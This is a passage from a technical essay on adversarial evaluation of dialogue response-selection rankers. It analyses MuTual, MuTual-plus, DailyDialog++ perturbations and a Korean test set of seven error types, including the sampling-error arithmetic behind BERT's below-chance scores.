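| None | 87.9% | 81.7% | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Word order reversed | 60.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Words shuffled | 69.3% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% |
| Only nouns kept | 60.1% | 27.9% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Common function words removed | 85.8% | 73.6% | 69.6% | 29.3% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 81.2% | 70.8% | 65.6% | 91.1% |

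Reversing the right response in Dana's conversation gives "again try you before days two for dry it let and it unplug then". This has the same word overlap with the context but is no longer a sentence. DEB accepted 60.0% of such reversals, so word order affects its decisions, but not enough for it to reject most of them. Word order affected the other models less. Sai and colleagues suggest that BERT+DNN is insensitive to it because the model pools the word vectors without explicitly modeling their order.

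With only its nouns left, the same reply would be the single word "days". DEB still accepted 60.1% of these noun-only responses, more than twice as many as either version of RUBER. One would expect this from a model that recognizes topics well and checks little else. BERT+DNN accepted none of them, although it accepted more adversarial responses than any other model, so a model evidently doesn't need to understand the conversation to reject a list of nouns.

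Some of the altered responses may still be acceptable. "Coffee" is a good answer to "What did you spill?", and reversing the word order of a one-word reply doesn't change it. Sai and colleagues treat reversed responses as wrong without reporting human ratings for them. They did collect ratings for 400 responses with function words removed or synonyms substituted, because it was unclear whether these should count as right. DEB's scores agreed with the human ratings better than the other models' scores did, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.68.

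These alterations help show what a model reacts to, but a retrieval system would hardly ever find them in its database. The adversarial responses are closer to what such a system has to handle, and DEB errs on them about as often.

### MuTual: four responses that all suit the topic

A person can reject a wrong response like "Push up the window" almost without thinking. For *MuTual*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) wanted wrong responses that take some reasoning to rule out, so they drew on the English listening exams of Chinese high schools. In these exams, students hear a conversation and answer a question about it by choosing one of three options. Language specialists design the exams so that most questions require reasoning.

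A response selection test has no separate question, so annotators had to turn each exam item into a choice of replies. They worked in four steps:

1. Cut the conversation at a point after the clues to the answer have appeared. Everything before the cut is the context.
2. Turn the correct option into a right response.
3. Turn the two incorrect options into wrong responses.
4. Write one more wrong response, based on the correct option.

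In one item, a man returns a phone that a woman left behind and asks whether she enjoyed her dinner. She says that it is hard to take the whole family out to eat but that his restaurant was perfect. The right response thanks her for the compliment. The three wrong responses would each make sense in some other conversation. In one, the man apologizes that she did not have a good time, which gets her attitude wrong. In another he says goodbye to a brother, and in the third he tells his "honey" to hurry up for dinner, both of which get wrong who the speakers are.

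Cui and colleagues encouraged annotators to copy phrases from the context into the wrong responses. As a result, 10.63% of the words in wrong responses also occur in the context, compared with 9.98% of those in right responses. Right responses therefore lose their usual advantage in word overlap, and a model that counts shared words should do no better than chance. TF-IDF, a word-matching formula that scored four times chance on Ubuntu, scores 27.9% here, where chance is 25%.

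Five annotators wrote the responses in *MuTual* (2020), and two inspectors discarded any item whose answer they doubted. The annotators were graduate students of English, and each practiced on batches of 170 items until their results were accurate enough. The finished set has 8,860 items with an average of 4.73 turns each, split 80/10/10 into training, development and test parts. The repository does not include the test answers, so researchers must submit their predictions for scoring.

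Cui and colleagues sorted a sample of the test items by the reasoning they require. The largest group, 31%, requires predicting what a speaker intends to do. Another 24% require combining several facts, 16% depend on the situation or the speakers' relationship, 13% on someone's attitude, and 7% on arithmetic. The remaining 9% need other common knowledge, such as that a fully booked restaurant must be popular. In one arithmetic item, a customer asks for two concert tickets and hears that they cost $9. The right response checks that each ticket is $4.50, while a wrong one suggests that $4.50 is the total.

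### Adding a safe reply

A retrieval system sometimes has no good candidate, as in a third of the lists that Wu and colleagues retrieved. The sensible choice is then a generic reply like "Could you repeat that?", which is almost never wrong but adds nothing to the conversation.

The variant MuTual-plus tests whether a model can recognize when a safe reply is the best choice. For each item, Cui and colleagues replaced one of the four candidates, picked at random, with a safe reply from a list. If they replaced the correct response, the safe reply became the correct choice. Otherwise, the original response remained correct and the safe reply counted as wrong.

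If every candidate is equally likely to be replaced, the safe reply is correct in a quarter of the items. A model that always chooses it would score 25%, the same as chance, and one that never chooses it could score at most 75%.

### The scores of 2020

Cui and colleagues trained most of their models on the training part of each set. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on more text. The models marked "joint" compare all four candidates before choosing, while the others score each candidate separately, as the rankers in the previous sections do. Three language-processing experts provided the human score.

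| | R_4@1, MuTual | R_4@1, MuTual-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| TF-IDF | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| SMN | 29.9% | 26.5% |
| DAM | 24.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 39.2% | 22.6% |
| BERT | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| BERT, joint | 66.7% | 58.0% |
| RoBERTa | 71.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, joint | 68.6% | 64.3% |
| Human experts | 93.8% | 93.0% |

The matching networks SMN and DAM score close to chance, although both scored above 70% on Ubuntu with ten candidates. Cui and colleagues conclude that text matching cannot solve this kind of problem. The small training set may partly explain the low scores, since these networks are not pretrained and normally learn from a million pairs.

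RoBERTa placed the right response among its top two in 89.2% of cases, so when it failed, it had usually ranked the right response second. It did worst on items that involve arithmetic or the speakers' situation. In one, it could not subtract six hours from 5:00 p.m. to get the time in New York.

The safe replies made the task harder for the pretrained models but hardly affected people. The models did especially badly when their training data contained no safe replies. When Cui and colleagues trained on MuTual and tested on MuTual-plus, RoBERTa scored 55.8% and its joint version only 40.2%. If the joint model had kept its 68.6% success rate on the ordinary candidates and never chosen the safe reply, it would have scored about 51%. It scored well below that, so it may have chosen the safe reply too often, or the unfamiliar candidate may have disrupted its comparison of the other three.

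### How much the candidates give away

Cui and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on the four responses alone, without the context. It still chose the right one in 43.7% of cases, and the joint version did so in 47.7%. They take the drop from around 70% as a sign that the context matters and that the dataset is of high quality.

Random guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores nearly twice that without reading the conversation must be using something in the responses themselves. Because the models were trained with full contexts, a model trained on the responses alone might score even higher.

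Annotators wrote the additional wrong response starting from the correct one, so the right response may often closely resemble another candidate, as with "$4.50 for each ticket" and "$4.50 in total". A model that compares the candidates could learn to favor those that resemble each other. Right responses may also sound more natural. Cui and colleagues did not investigate these possible clues, but some of the 71.3% probably comes from them rather than from reasoning about the conversation. Shuffling the order of the utterances lowered the joint model's score by only 3.8 points, which also suggests that it was not following the conversation closely.

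### After 2020

Models quickly approached human performance. *Filling the Gap of Utterance-aware and Speaker-aware Representation for Multi-turn Dialogue* (September 2020) reported a gain of 1.6 points over ELECTRA, already a strong model for the task. *Channel-aware Decoupling Network for Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (2023) reports that ELECTRA scored 90.0% on the MuTual test, and 91.6% with an added network that separates the speakers and utterances. The higher score is 2.2 points below that of human experts. Both versions put the right response in the top two more often than the experts did.

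Most of the improvement came from better pretrained models. Adding the same network to a BERT model raised its score from 65.6% to 69.2%, while replacing BERT with ELECTRA gained more than 24 points. Size accounts for some of that gain, because the ELECTRA model was the large version and the BERT model was the base version.

Safe replies remained difficult for longer. In *PathReasoner* (2024), the large version of RoBERTa scores 87.46% on MuTual and 80.47% on MuTual-plus, and the best model scores 88.93% and 81.49%. Both models must be choosing the safe reply correctly at least sometimes, because a model that never did so could score at most 75% on MuTual-plus.

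### Why pretraining helped on one set and not the other

The results on the two datasets seem to conflict. A very large amount of additional pretraining barely helped with on-topic wrong responses on DailyDialog++, but a better pretrained model made a large difference on MuTual.

The main reason is probably the difference in fine-tuning data. The DailyDialog++ results above come from models that were trained with only unrelated responses as negatives, then tested against on-topic ones. Models for MuTual train on about 7,000 items in which every wrong response is on topic. Matching the topic doesn't help with these items, so training makes the model rely more on other evidence, and a stronger pretrained model can use more of it. Rankers are usually trained on random negatives, like the DailyDialog++ models, so a high MuTual score is weak evidence of how well they would handle on-topic errors.

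The two tasks also define a wrong response differently. In DailyDialog++, a model has to reject a wrong response even if there is nothing better, whereas a wrong response in MuTual only has to be worse than the right one. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some of their wrong responses could be reasonable in extreme cases. A model might therefore rank MuTual's candidates correctly and still accept several of them if it judged each one separately.

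Neither dataset labels why a wrong response is wrong. DailyDialog++ marks a response only as right, random or adversarial, and the categories in MuTual describe the reasoning that leads to the right choice. If a model accepts a wrong response from either set, the labels don't show whether it overlooked a negation, confused the speakers or got the tense wrong.

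## Seven kinds of wrong response in the Korean test set

Han and colleagues labeled each wrong response in their test set with the kind of mistake it contains. This let them score a model separately on negation, tense, confusion over who did what, and four other types of error. They built the set at Kakao Enterprise, a South Korean technology company, and its conversations are in everyday Korean. The examples below are their English translations.

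### From a service log to 2,220 choices

Han and colleagues went through the incorrect responses in their service log and sorted the frequent errors into seven types. Five annotators then wrote 200 short conversations. For each, they wrote two right responses and any number of wrong ones that followed the type definitions. Experts reviewed and filtered the results.

Each test item gives the model a context, one right response and one wrong response. The model succeeds if it scores the right response higher, so chance is 50%. Each conversation has two right responses, and each is paired with every wrong one, so a conversation with five wrong responses yields ten items. The set has 1,110 wrong responses and 2,220 items.

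The model in the table is a BERT cross-encoder that Han and colleagues fine-tuned on 500,000 Korean pairs, half of them with random negatives. They trained it ten times and averaged the scores.

| Type | What makes the response wrong | Choices | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | It repeats an utterance from the context | 400 | 12.9% |
| Negation | It has a negation too many or too few | 454 | 36.1% |
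| Tense | Its tense does not fit the context | 158 | 41.8% |
| Subject-object | It confuses who did something, or to whom | 374 | 55.0% |
| Lexical contradiction | A key word has an opposite or incompatible meaning | 254 | 41.1% |
| Interrogative word | It asks for information the speakers have already given | 236 | 46.1% |
| Topic | A word or sentence suits the topic but not the conversation | 344 | 50.7% |

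The types come from the service log, but the number of choices per type depends on what the annotators wrote. Negation makes up 20% of the set and tense 7%. Han and colleagues do not report how often each error occurred in the service, so these shares may be far from what users encounter.

A model that overlooks the errors would score about 50%. Suppose an annotator adds "not" to a right response. A model that ignores "not" rates the two versions almost equally, so it picks the right one about half the time. When the altered version is compared with the other right response in the conversation, the model picks it about as often as it would have picked the original, which is also about half the time if neither right response is generally better than the other.

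A score well below 50% needs a further explanation. One possibility is that the wrong responses reuse more words from the context, so a low score may come partly from the wording around an error rather than the error itself. Han and colleagues do not report the word overlap of the right and wrong responses in this set.

### Repetition

In the example, A says "I'm hungry" and B asks what A wants to eat. The wrong response is "I'm hungry" again. It doesn't answer B's question or tell B anything new.

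To reject a repeated utterance, a model has to detect the repetition and count the match against the response. Models trained on random negatives learn the opposite shortcut, which is to count a match in the response's favor. BERT chose the repeated utterance 87.1% of the time, so the weakness that Whang and colleagues found on Ubuntu also appears in everyday Korean.

Repetition works the same way in English, and so does a filter for repeated utterances. Because repetition is common in the set and very hard for BERT, it lowers BERT's average score from 45.2% on the other six types to 39.4% on all seven.

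### Negation

A tells B to wrap up before going outside, B asks why, and A answers that it is freezing cold. The wrong response is "Yes, indeed. It's not that cold today," in which B agrees with A and then denies what A said. A model has to work out what the speakers have established and whether the response affirms or denies it. BERT did this in 36.1% of the choices.

Korean has two main ways to negate a sentence. Short-form negation puts a small word before the verb, and long-form negation puts a negative auxiliary verb after it. Kim (2016), in *Negation and related phenomena*, illustrates them with these sentences, in which *-ss-* marks the past:

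| Form | Korean | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with *an* (안) | Kim-un an ttena-ss-ta | Kim did not leave |
| Short, with *mos* (못) | Kim-un mos ttena-ss-ta | Kim could not leave |
| Long, with *anh-* (않-) | Kim-un ttena-ci anh-ass-ta | Kim did not leave |

Kim describes the short and long forms as essentially synonymous, so a model has to recognize the same reversal in two places. The short form is especially easy to miss because it adds only *an*, a single syllable in Korean script. Loewen points out in *Negation in Korean* that nothing else distinguishes such a sentence from its affirmative version.

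The annotators used both short forms and three auxiliaries. One auxiliary, *-ci malta* (-지 말다), forms negative commands such as "Don't leave". Han and Lee note in *On Negative Imperatives in Korean* that short negation with *an* cannot form a negative command.

Some Korean verbs are negative without any marker. *Beyond the negator* (2025) discusses two of them, *eps-* ("not exist") and *molu-* ("not know"). Replacing "know" with *molu-* reverses a response as completely as adding *an* does. But the definition of the negation type mentions only negative adverbs and auxiliaries, so an annotator might have labeled such a response as lexical contradiction.

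Models also make negation errors in English, even though English usually changes more of the sentence, as when "left" becomes "did not leave". *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) examined eight corpora for six language-understanding tasks and found that they barely cover negation. Models trained on them had trouble with negated examples, especially when the negation affected the answer. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) used pairs of English texts that differ only in whether a verb is negative. Of the four pretrained models tested, only the large version of RoBERTa behaved roughly as it should, and all four often predicted the word that the context ruled out. Neither study tested response selection, but both suggest that the weakness is not limited to Korean.

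Translating the Korean items would still take care. *X-RiSAWOZ* (2023), which presents a multilingual dialogue dataset, reports that "yes" in reply to "Isn't it hot?" means "it is hot" in English but "it is not hot" in Korean. Translators sometimes got this wrong, and the annotations had to be corrected by hand. A literal translation of a Korean test item could likewise turn a right response into a wrong one.

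Current large language models are much less sensitive to negation. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), models judged Korean customer-support conversations against written criteria. Rewording a positive criterion as an equivalent negative one changed the verdict of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.5% of cases when the criteria were in Korean, and in none when they were in English. The negation was in the criterion and not in the response, so the result is only loosely comparable with BERT's score.

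### Tense

A can't wait to watch the film *Joker*. B has seen it and was impressed, and A says, "Wow! I should watch it." The response "You really enjoyed it" is wrong because A has not seen the film. B could say "You will really enjoy it" instead.

The response is wrong only because it combines the past tense with "you", so a model has to keep track of what has happened and to whom. The past tense itself fits the conversation, since B has just used it about the same film, and B could reasonably say "I really enjoyed it".

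Korean marks tense with a suffix inside the verb. In Kim's sentences above, *-ss-* marks the leaving as past, and *-keyss-* (겠) in the same position can mark it as future. The annotators added or replaced such suffixes, or used other expressions of time. The change can be as small as one syllable, as with negation.

The suffix *-keyss-* can also express a speaker's intention or guess, so an annotator who adds it to make a response wrong has to make sure that the response is still wrong when read as a guess.

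Tense errors are also possible in English, where "you enjoyed it" and "you will enjoy it" differ just as clearly. BERT chose the correct response 41.8% of the time in Korean.

### Subject and object

A loves the band BTS, and B asks why. A answers, "Songs are great", leaving out "their". The wrong response is "Thanks", meaning "thanks for complimenting me", which would make sense only if B were in the band.

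Korean speakers leave out words that listeners can work out for themselves, including the subject and object of a verb. Linguists call this zero anaphora. Lee estimates in *A reconsideration of the omission of first and second person subjects* that spoken Korean omits roughly 70% to 80% of "I" and "you" subjects.

To understand such a sentence, a listener has to infer from the conversation who or what is missing. *Korean to English Translation Using Synchronous TAGs* describes how a program can do this by looking for the closest topic that fits what the verb requires. The subject of "said" has to be animate, so the program can choose Tom rather than a report. In this system the object of "lost" has to be inanimate, so there the program can choose the report.

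That procedure would not resolve the BTS example so easily, because either the band or B could have songs, and only the earlier utterances show that A means the band's. A model therefore has to identify whose songs A means, then detect that the thanks come from someone else.

The subject-object type changes most in English. *Designing the Business Conversation Corpus* (2020) contrasts English with Japanese, which, like Korean, lets speakers omit subjects and objects. English generally requires them, so a translator has to add a pronoun that the original lacks. The team put 322 Japanese sentences through Google Translate and found 18 errors involving pronouns for omitted words.

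An English speaker would say "Their songs are great", and "their" would be a direct clue that the praise is not for B. English speakers can still confuse who did what, but their sentences would usually include the pronouns. BERT's 55.0% is therefore a poor guide to how well a similar model would do on this type in English. It is the highest of the seven scores, but only five points above chance.

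### Opposites, questions and related words

For lexical contradiction, the annotators replaced a key word in a correct response with its opposite or with another word that cannot stand in for it, such as "snow" for "rain". In the example, A says it's freezing cold today and B replies, "Yes, indeed. It's way too hot out today." A model has to distinguish "hot" from "cold", which is difficult if it learns from text, because opposites tend to appear in similar sentences. BERT scored 41.1% on this type.

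The interrogative-word type consists of questions that begin with words such as "who", "when" or "why" and ask for something the speakers have already made clear. In one example, A mentions seeing someone called Jennie today, B asks what she looks like, and A says, "Looks so pretty", omitting "she". The wrong response is "Who's so pretty?" A model has to keep track of both what the speakers have said and what they have implied. Han and colleagues consider this type hard because it requires understanding the who, what, when, where, why and how of a conversation. People do sometimes repeat a question because they misheard, so the experts who reviewed these responses had to make a finer judgment than with "hot" and "cold". BERT scored 46.1% on this type.

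For the topic type, the annotators replaced a key word or sentence with one that often occurs in conversations on the same subject but does not fit the one at hand. In one example, A says the weather is nice, B seems unsure, and A confirms that it is sunny and warm. The wrong response is "Bring your umbrella with you." To reject it, a model has to know what people use umbrellas for and combine that with today's weather, because "umbrella" and "sunny" are not opposites and the response does not directly contradict A. BERT scored 50.7%.

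All three types carry over to English with little change. The Jennie example works even with "she" added, since the question would be just as unnecessary. The types overlap, though. Han and colleagues acknowledge that topic errors resemble lexical contradictions, and a response that mentions snow on a rainy day could plausibly be either type.

### Seven categories from English data

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues also identified seven kinds of error in English responses. They examined responses generated by models, candidates from retrieval systems, and wrong responses that people wrote for DailyDialog++. They based their categories partly on earlier classifications of errors in dialogue and automatic summaries. The last column below shows roughly how their categories match the Korean types.

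| Category | Example | Closest Korean type |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entities or actors | Told "I am so happy that you are doing okay", the speaker says a friend is always happy | Subject-object |
| Incorrect time | Asked about plans for Monday, the speaker describes what happened yesterday | Tense |
| Contradictory or extraneous details | Asked about a stay, the speaker says the concert was enjoyable | Negation, lexical contradiction |
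| Incorrect speaker | Asked what salary they expect, an applicant offers extra pay for overtime | Subject-object |
| Does not address the context | Asked to choose a main course, a diner talks about knowing how to make noodles | Topic |
| Incorrect strategy, such as the wrong emotion or style | Told that someone can't find the paper clips, the speaker replies "Ok, great work" | None |
| Poor language | The response is ungrammatical or repeats itself | None |

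The agreement on tense and confused speakers is encouraging because one group worked from a Korean service log and the other from English data. Gupta and colleagues mark both categories as frequent in retrieval systems but not in models that write their own responses. This makes sense, since a retrieved response comes from someone else's conversation, where the events may have happened already or the roles may have been different.

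The English list has no separate category for a question that someone has already answered. It includes repetition only as a form of poor language, whereas the Korean set has a type for well-formed sentences that repeat an earlier utterance. The Korean set does not test for responses with the wrong emotion, though a retrieval system could easily make that mistake, for example by congratulating someone who has lost something.

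The two lists also classify different things. The Korean types mostly describe a change an annotator made on purpose, and each wrong response belongs to one type. The English categories describe faults a reader finds afterwards, so one response can have several. In the salary example, the response has the wrong speaker and doesn't answer the question.

To see which errors models miss, Gupta and colleagues randomly selected 200 contexts from DailyDialog++ in which at least one of their models had accepted an adversarial response, and categorized the errors. The two most common categories for a model trained on random negatives were responses that did not address the context and responses with contradictory or extraneous details.

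These categories may be common among the errors only because they are common in DailyDialog++. Gupta and colleagues do not report what share of each category the models rejected, so their results do not show which categories are hardest. The Korean set, by contrast, gives an accuracy for each type but does not show how often the type occurs in practice.

Failure to address the context is also hard to mark. Gupta and colleagues found that their models gave low scores to some good responses because they were indirect. If someone asks "Will you join us for the concert?", "It is supposed to rain this week" is a reasonable reply. So a model could get better at rejecting irrelevant remarks by also rejecting good indirect replies, and a test that contains only direct right responses would not reveal this.

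### Which differences between the types survive

BERT scored lower on tense than on interrogative words, and lower on interrogative words than on topic. This order may not reflect how hard each kind is, because the scores come from a limited number of wrong responses and some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The 158 tense choices contain only 79 different wrong responses, since each appears twice, once with each right response. The two results are likely to be similar. If the model gives "You really enjoyed it" a very high score, it will probably prefer it to both of the right responses. Counting each wrong response once gives a cautious estimate of the sampling error:

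$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy and $m$ is the number of distinct wrong responses. For tense, this is $\sqrt{0.418\times 0.582/79}$, or about 5.5 percentage points. If the two results were completely independent, it would be 3.9 points.

Han and colleagues report a smaller figure of 2.3 points beside the tense score, but this is the standard deviation across the ten training runs. All ten models were tested on the same 79 wrong responses, so more runs would make the average more precise for those 79 without showing how the model would do on others. If the annotators had thought of easier examples, all ten models might have scored higher.

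| Type | Distinct wrong responses | Accuracy | Spread over training runs | Sampling error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 200 | 12.9% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 8–18% |
| Negation | 227 | 36.1% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 30–42% |
| Lexical contradiction | 127 | 41.1% | 1.8 | 4.4 | 33–50% |
| Tense | 79 | 41.8% | 2.3 | 5.5 | 31–53% |
| Interrogative word | 118 | 46.1% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 37–55% |
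| Topic | 172 | 50.7% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 43–58% |
| Subject-object | 187 | 55.0% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 48–62% |

Repetition is easily the hardest type for this model. Its score is at least 23 points below every other, and each of those gaps is more than four times its own sampling error. (The sampling error of a gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.)

BERT's score on negation is also clearly below chance, by 13.9 points, or more than four sampling errors. Negation and repetition are the only types for which we can confidently say that BERT picks the wrong response more often than chance. Its negation score is 18.9 points below its subject-object score (3.9 sampling errors) and 14.6 points below its topic score (2.9 sampling errors).

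The seven types form 21 pairs, so we would expect about one pair to differ by at least two sampling errors even if the model were equally good at all seven types. The gap between negation and topic is probably still real, but the 13.9-point gap between lexical contradiction and subject-object (2.4 sampling errors) is less certain.

Sampling error is too large to establish the rest of the order. Tense, lexical contradiction, interrogative word and topic are all within two sampling errors of each other, and negation is not clearly harder than the first three. Lexical contradiction is 8.9 points below chance, about two sampling errors, but with seven types there is a fair chance that one would fall that far by luck. Tense could be well below chance or slightly above it.

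These estimates treat the wrong responses as independent, but all those in a conversation are compared with the same two right responses, so one unusually weak right response can lower several scores at once. The error for a single type could therefore be larger than the table suggests, while differences between types might be more precise because part of the effect cancels out. Han and colleagues have released the test set, so anyone who runs a model on it could check this by resampling whole conversations.

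BERT does poorly on all seven types, even allowing for the uncertainty. The highest range in the table ends at 62%, which would be a poor result for a choice between two responses. The set is too small to rank most of the types by difficulty. For a five-point difference between two types to equal two sampling errors, the set would need about 800 distinct wrong responses of each type, and its largest type has 227.

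## How far in-domain and adversarial scores diverge

The BERT cross-encoder that did badly on the seven Korean error types did well on an ordinary test. Han and colleagues gave it three tests: an in-domain test, the 2,220 adversarial choices described above, and a test whose candidates were the ten highest-ranked results from a bi-encoder's search of an utterance database. Three people labeled each of these candidates as right or wrong.

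| Test | Candidates | Right responses | Where the wrong ones come from | Chance level | BERT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 10 | 1 | Other conversations, at random | 10% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 1 | Annotators, who built in a particular error | 50% | 39.4% |
| Retrieved candidates | 10 | 4.4 on average | The bi-encoder's top ten | About 44% | 36.2% |

The second and third scores are less than half the first, but subtracting one score from another can mislead because the three tests have different chance levels. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among ten, so the fall from 86.4% to 39.4% is larger than it looks.

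### From ten candidates to two

We can compare the in-domain and adversarial tests by measuring how often BERT scores the right response above one particular wrong response. On the adversarial test, this rate is the score itself, 39.4%. On the in-domain test, we can calculate a range for it.

In 86.4% of the in-domain lists, the right response came first, so it beat all nine random negatives. In the other 13.6%, it lost to at least one of them. If it came last every time, it beat none. If it came second every time, it beat eight of the nine. The share of all pairs that the right response won, $w$, must therefore satisfy

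$$0.864 \;\le\; w \;\le\; 0.864 + 0.136\times\tfrac{8}{9} = 0.985$$

So BERT ranks the right response above a given random negative between 86.4% and 98.5% of the time. The drop to 39.4% is therefore between 47 and 59 percentage points.

The true value is probably in the upper part of this range, since a model that ranks the right response first in most lists seldom ranks it last in the rest. On Ubuntu, for example, Whang and colleagues' BERT model ranked the right response first in 82.0% of lists and had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.887. The lists it got right contribute 0.820 to that mean, which leaves 0.067 for the remaining 18%, or an average reciprocal rank of 0.37 in those lists. To average 0.37, the right response must have beaten between 60% and 80% of the negatives in them. The lower figure assumes that it always came second or last, and the higher one that it always came second or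 third. Over all lists, the right response beat between 92.9% and 96.5% of the negatives.

If the Korean model's errors are similar, it chose correctly in about 95% to 97% of its in-domain pairs, and the drop is 55 to 58 points. This estimate relies on results from another language and corpus, whereas the 47-point figure follows from the reported scores alone.

Some of the misses may not be mistakes. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) points out that random sampling often picks "I don't know" as a wrong candidate, though that reply is acceptable in many conversations. If the Korean in-domain lists contain such candidates, BERT was sometimes marked wrong for choosing a reasonable reply, and it is a little better at rejecting unrelated responses than 86.4% suggests.

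### Why a score below chance is worse than ignorance

Guessing between two responses gives a score of about 50%. A model that reliably scores below that must be using some difference between the responses that leads it to the wrong one. Choosing the response that BERT scored lower would be right in 60.6% of the adversarial choices, so BERT's scores do help distinguish the two responses, but BERT tends to score the wrong one higher.

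We can put a minimum on how often this happens. Suppose that BERT recognizes the right response in a share $e$ of the choices, prefers the wrong one because of some shortcut in a share $s$, and guesses in the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=e+\frac{1-e-s}{2}, \qquad s-e = 1-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

At a score of 39.4%, $s-e$ is 21.2 percentage points. Even if BERT never recognized a right response for good reasons, something drew it to the wrong one in at least 21.2% of the choices. If it did recognize the right response in 20% of the choices, it was misled in 41.2%. A score of exactly 50% means only that $s$ and $e$ are equal. The simplest explanation is that the model can't tell which response is right, but a model that is right for good reasons as often as it is misled would also score 50%.

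Repetition accounts for a large part of the shortfall. BERT made about 875 correct choices out of 2,220, and only about 52 of the 400 repetition choices were among them. Without repetition, its average is

$$\frac{2220\times 0.394-400\times 0.129}{2220-400}=\frac{874.7-51.6}{1820}=45.2\%$$

The drop from the in-domain test is then at least 41 points instead of 47. The evidence that BERT systematically ranks wrong responses above correct ones becomes much weaker, because $s-e$ falls from 21.2 points to 9.6.

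Sampling error matters more for the average over the six remaining types. They have 910 distinct wrong responses, and if these were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points, so the average of 45.2% would be almost three standard errors below chance. But the responses come from only 200 conversations. In the worst case, where BERT gets all the choices in a conversation right or all of them wrong, the standard error rises to 3.5 points and 45.2% is consistent with random guessing. Even then, the overall score of 39.4% is about three standard errors below chance.

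BERT clearly tends to rank wrong responses above correct ones on the test as a whole. On the six types other than repetition, its score is close enough to 50% that it may mostly be failing to detect the errors.

### Differences between the conversations

The in-domain and adversarial tests differ in more than their wrong responses. The adversarial conversations are shorter, averaging 2.9 turns compared with 4.6. Annotators wrote the adversarial conversations and both the right and wrong responses, whereas the in-domain conversations come from the corpora BERT was trained on. Any of these differences could lower the score even if the wrong responses were easy.

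A shorter conversation gives a model less context. In Dana's conversation about the wet laptop, someone who saw only the last utterance, "No, I pressed the power button right away", could not tell that anything needed to dry. Text from a new source may also make a model's scores less reliable, because the model was not trained on sentences in that style.

These problems mostly make a model less certain, which moves its score on a two-way choice towards 50%. They could therefore explain up to 36.4 points of the 47-point gap, since 36.4 points is the distance from 86.4% to chance. The other 10.6 points are below chance, so explaining them requires a reason for BERT to prefer the wrong response.

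Conversation length could also contribute to that preference, at least for repetition. The repeated question in Dana's conversation has a Jaccard similarity of 0.30 to its context, which has 23 distinct words. If the context had only 14, the similarity would be 0.50. A model that relies on overlap would therefore score the same question higher in the shorter conversation.

A simple control would separate the effect of the conversations from that of the wrong responses. It would keep the 200 adversarial conversations and their right responses but replace each wrong response with a random one from another conversation in the set, so the conversation lengths and the annotators' style would stay the same. If BERT still scored the right response higher 95% of the time, the annotators' wrong responses would account for essentially the whole fall. If it did so only 70% of the time, a large part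 would come from the conversations themselves. Han and colleagues report no such control, though their released test set contains everything needed to run it.

Other groups did hold the conversations fixed and still found large falls, such as the 49.9 points that the cross-encoder of Lee and colleagues lost on PersonaChat. The Ubuntu test of Whang and colleagues allows a closer comparison with the Korean result because we can turn it into pairs as well. BERT ranked the right response first in 19.9% of the lists that contained a copied utterance, so it ranked the right response above the copy in at least that share. It may also have done so in lists where a random negative came first. The test kept the right response and eight of the random negatives from each original list, and a random negative had beaten the right response in only 18.0% of those original lists. The right response therefore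 beat the copy in at most 19.9% + 18.0% = 37.9% of the lists.

On the same Ubuntu conversations, BERT ranked the right response above a random negative at least 92.9% of the time, but above a copied utterance at most 37.9% of the time, which is well below chance. The length and source of the conversations cannot explain this drop of at least 55 points, because they were the same in both tests. The Korean model scored even lower on repetition, at 12.9%, possibly in part because the Korean conversations were shorter.

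For errors other than repetition, the best controlled evidence comes from DailyDialog++, where DEB's accuracy fell by 21.5 points but the model still clearly tended to rate right responses above on-topic wrong ones. DailyDialog++ is in English and its wrong responses do not follow the Korean types, so the Korean control could give a different result. Still, the DailyDialog++ result suggests that new sentences with errors make a model's judgment worse without usually reversing it, which fits the 45.2% better than the 39.4%.

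### What a retriever leaves for the ranker

Han and colleagues argue that a chatbot's retriever unintentionally has the same effect as annotators who deliberately write misleading responses. They are responding to the concern that an adversarial test might exaggerate a problem that seldom arises in practice, since nobody deliberately writes misleading responses for a real chatbot's database.

In Dana's conversation, a retriever would probably return the repeated question but not "The last train leaves at ten". The retriever removes nearly all the candidates that resemble random negatives before the ranker scores the rest.

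The in-domain score therefore mostly measures how well the ranker does a job the retriever has already done. This part of the argument is convincing without any test. The harm depends on how many of the remaining wrong candidates contain errors that the ranker misses. The test with retrieved candidates is meant to show the effect in a realistic setting.

BERT's 36.2% on that test is weaker support than it appears. It is 50 points below the in-domain score on lists of the same length, but the retriever brings in so many right responses that choosing at random would score about 44%, nearly eight points more than BERT. BERT's score is also close to the adversarial score of 39.4%, but that closeness isn't meaningful because one test offers two candidates and the other ten. All the other models that Han and colleagues tested, including those they trained to resist shortcuts, also scored below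 44%.

They do not discuss this, although it changes what the result means. Douban is a useful comparison because its test also uses retrieved candidates. Wu and colleagues retrieved them from an index of 15 million posts and replies on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. Their best model reached a P@1 of 39.7%, only 3.5 points above the Korean BERT model. But the Douban lists averaged 1.18 right responses, so chance was about 12%. If that average includes the third of the lists with no right response, and the scoring leaves those lists out, chance was about 18%. The Douban model therefore scored at least twice as high as chance, while BERT on the Korean lists apparently scored below chance.

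### How every model could score below chance

One possibility is that the result is exactly what it seems to be, and rankers trained on random negatives do choose worse than at random from a retriever's shortlist. This would not take many bad candidates. Suppose that BERT is no better than chance on most lists but always chooses wrongly when a list contains an utterance that nearly repeats the context. If a share $x$ of the lists contain one, its score is

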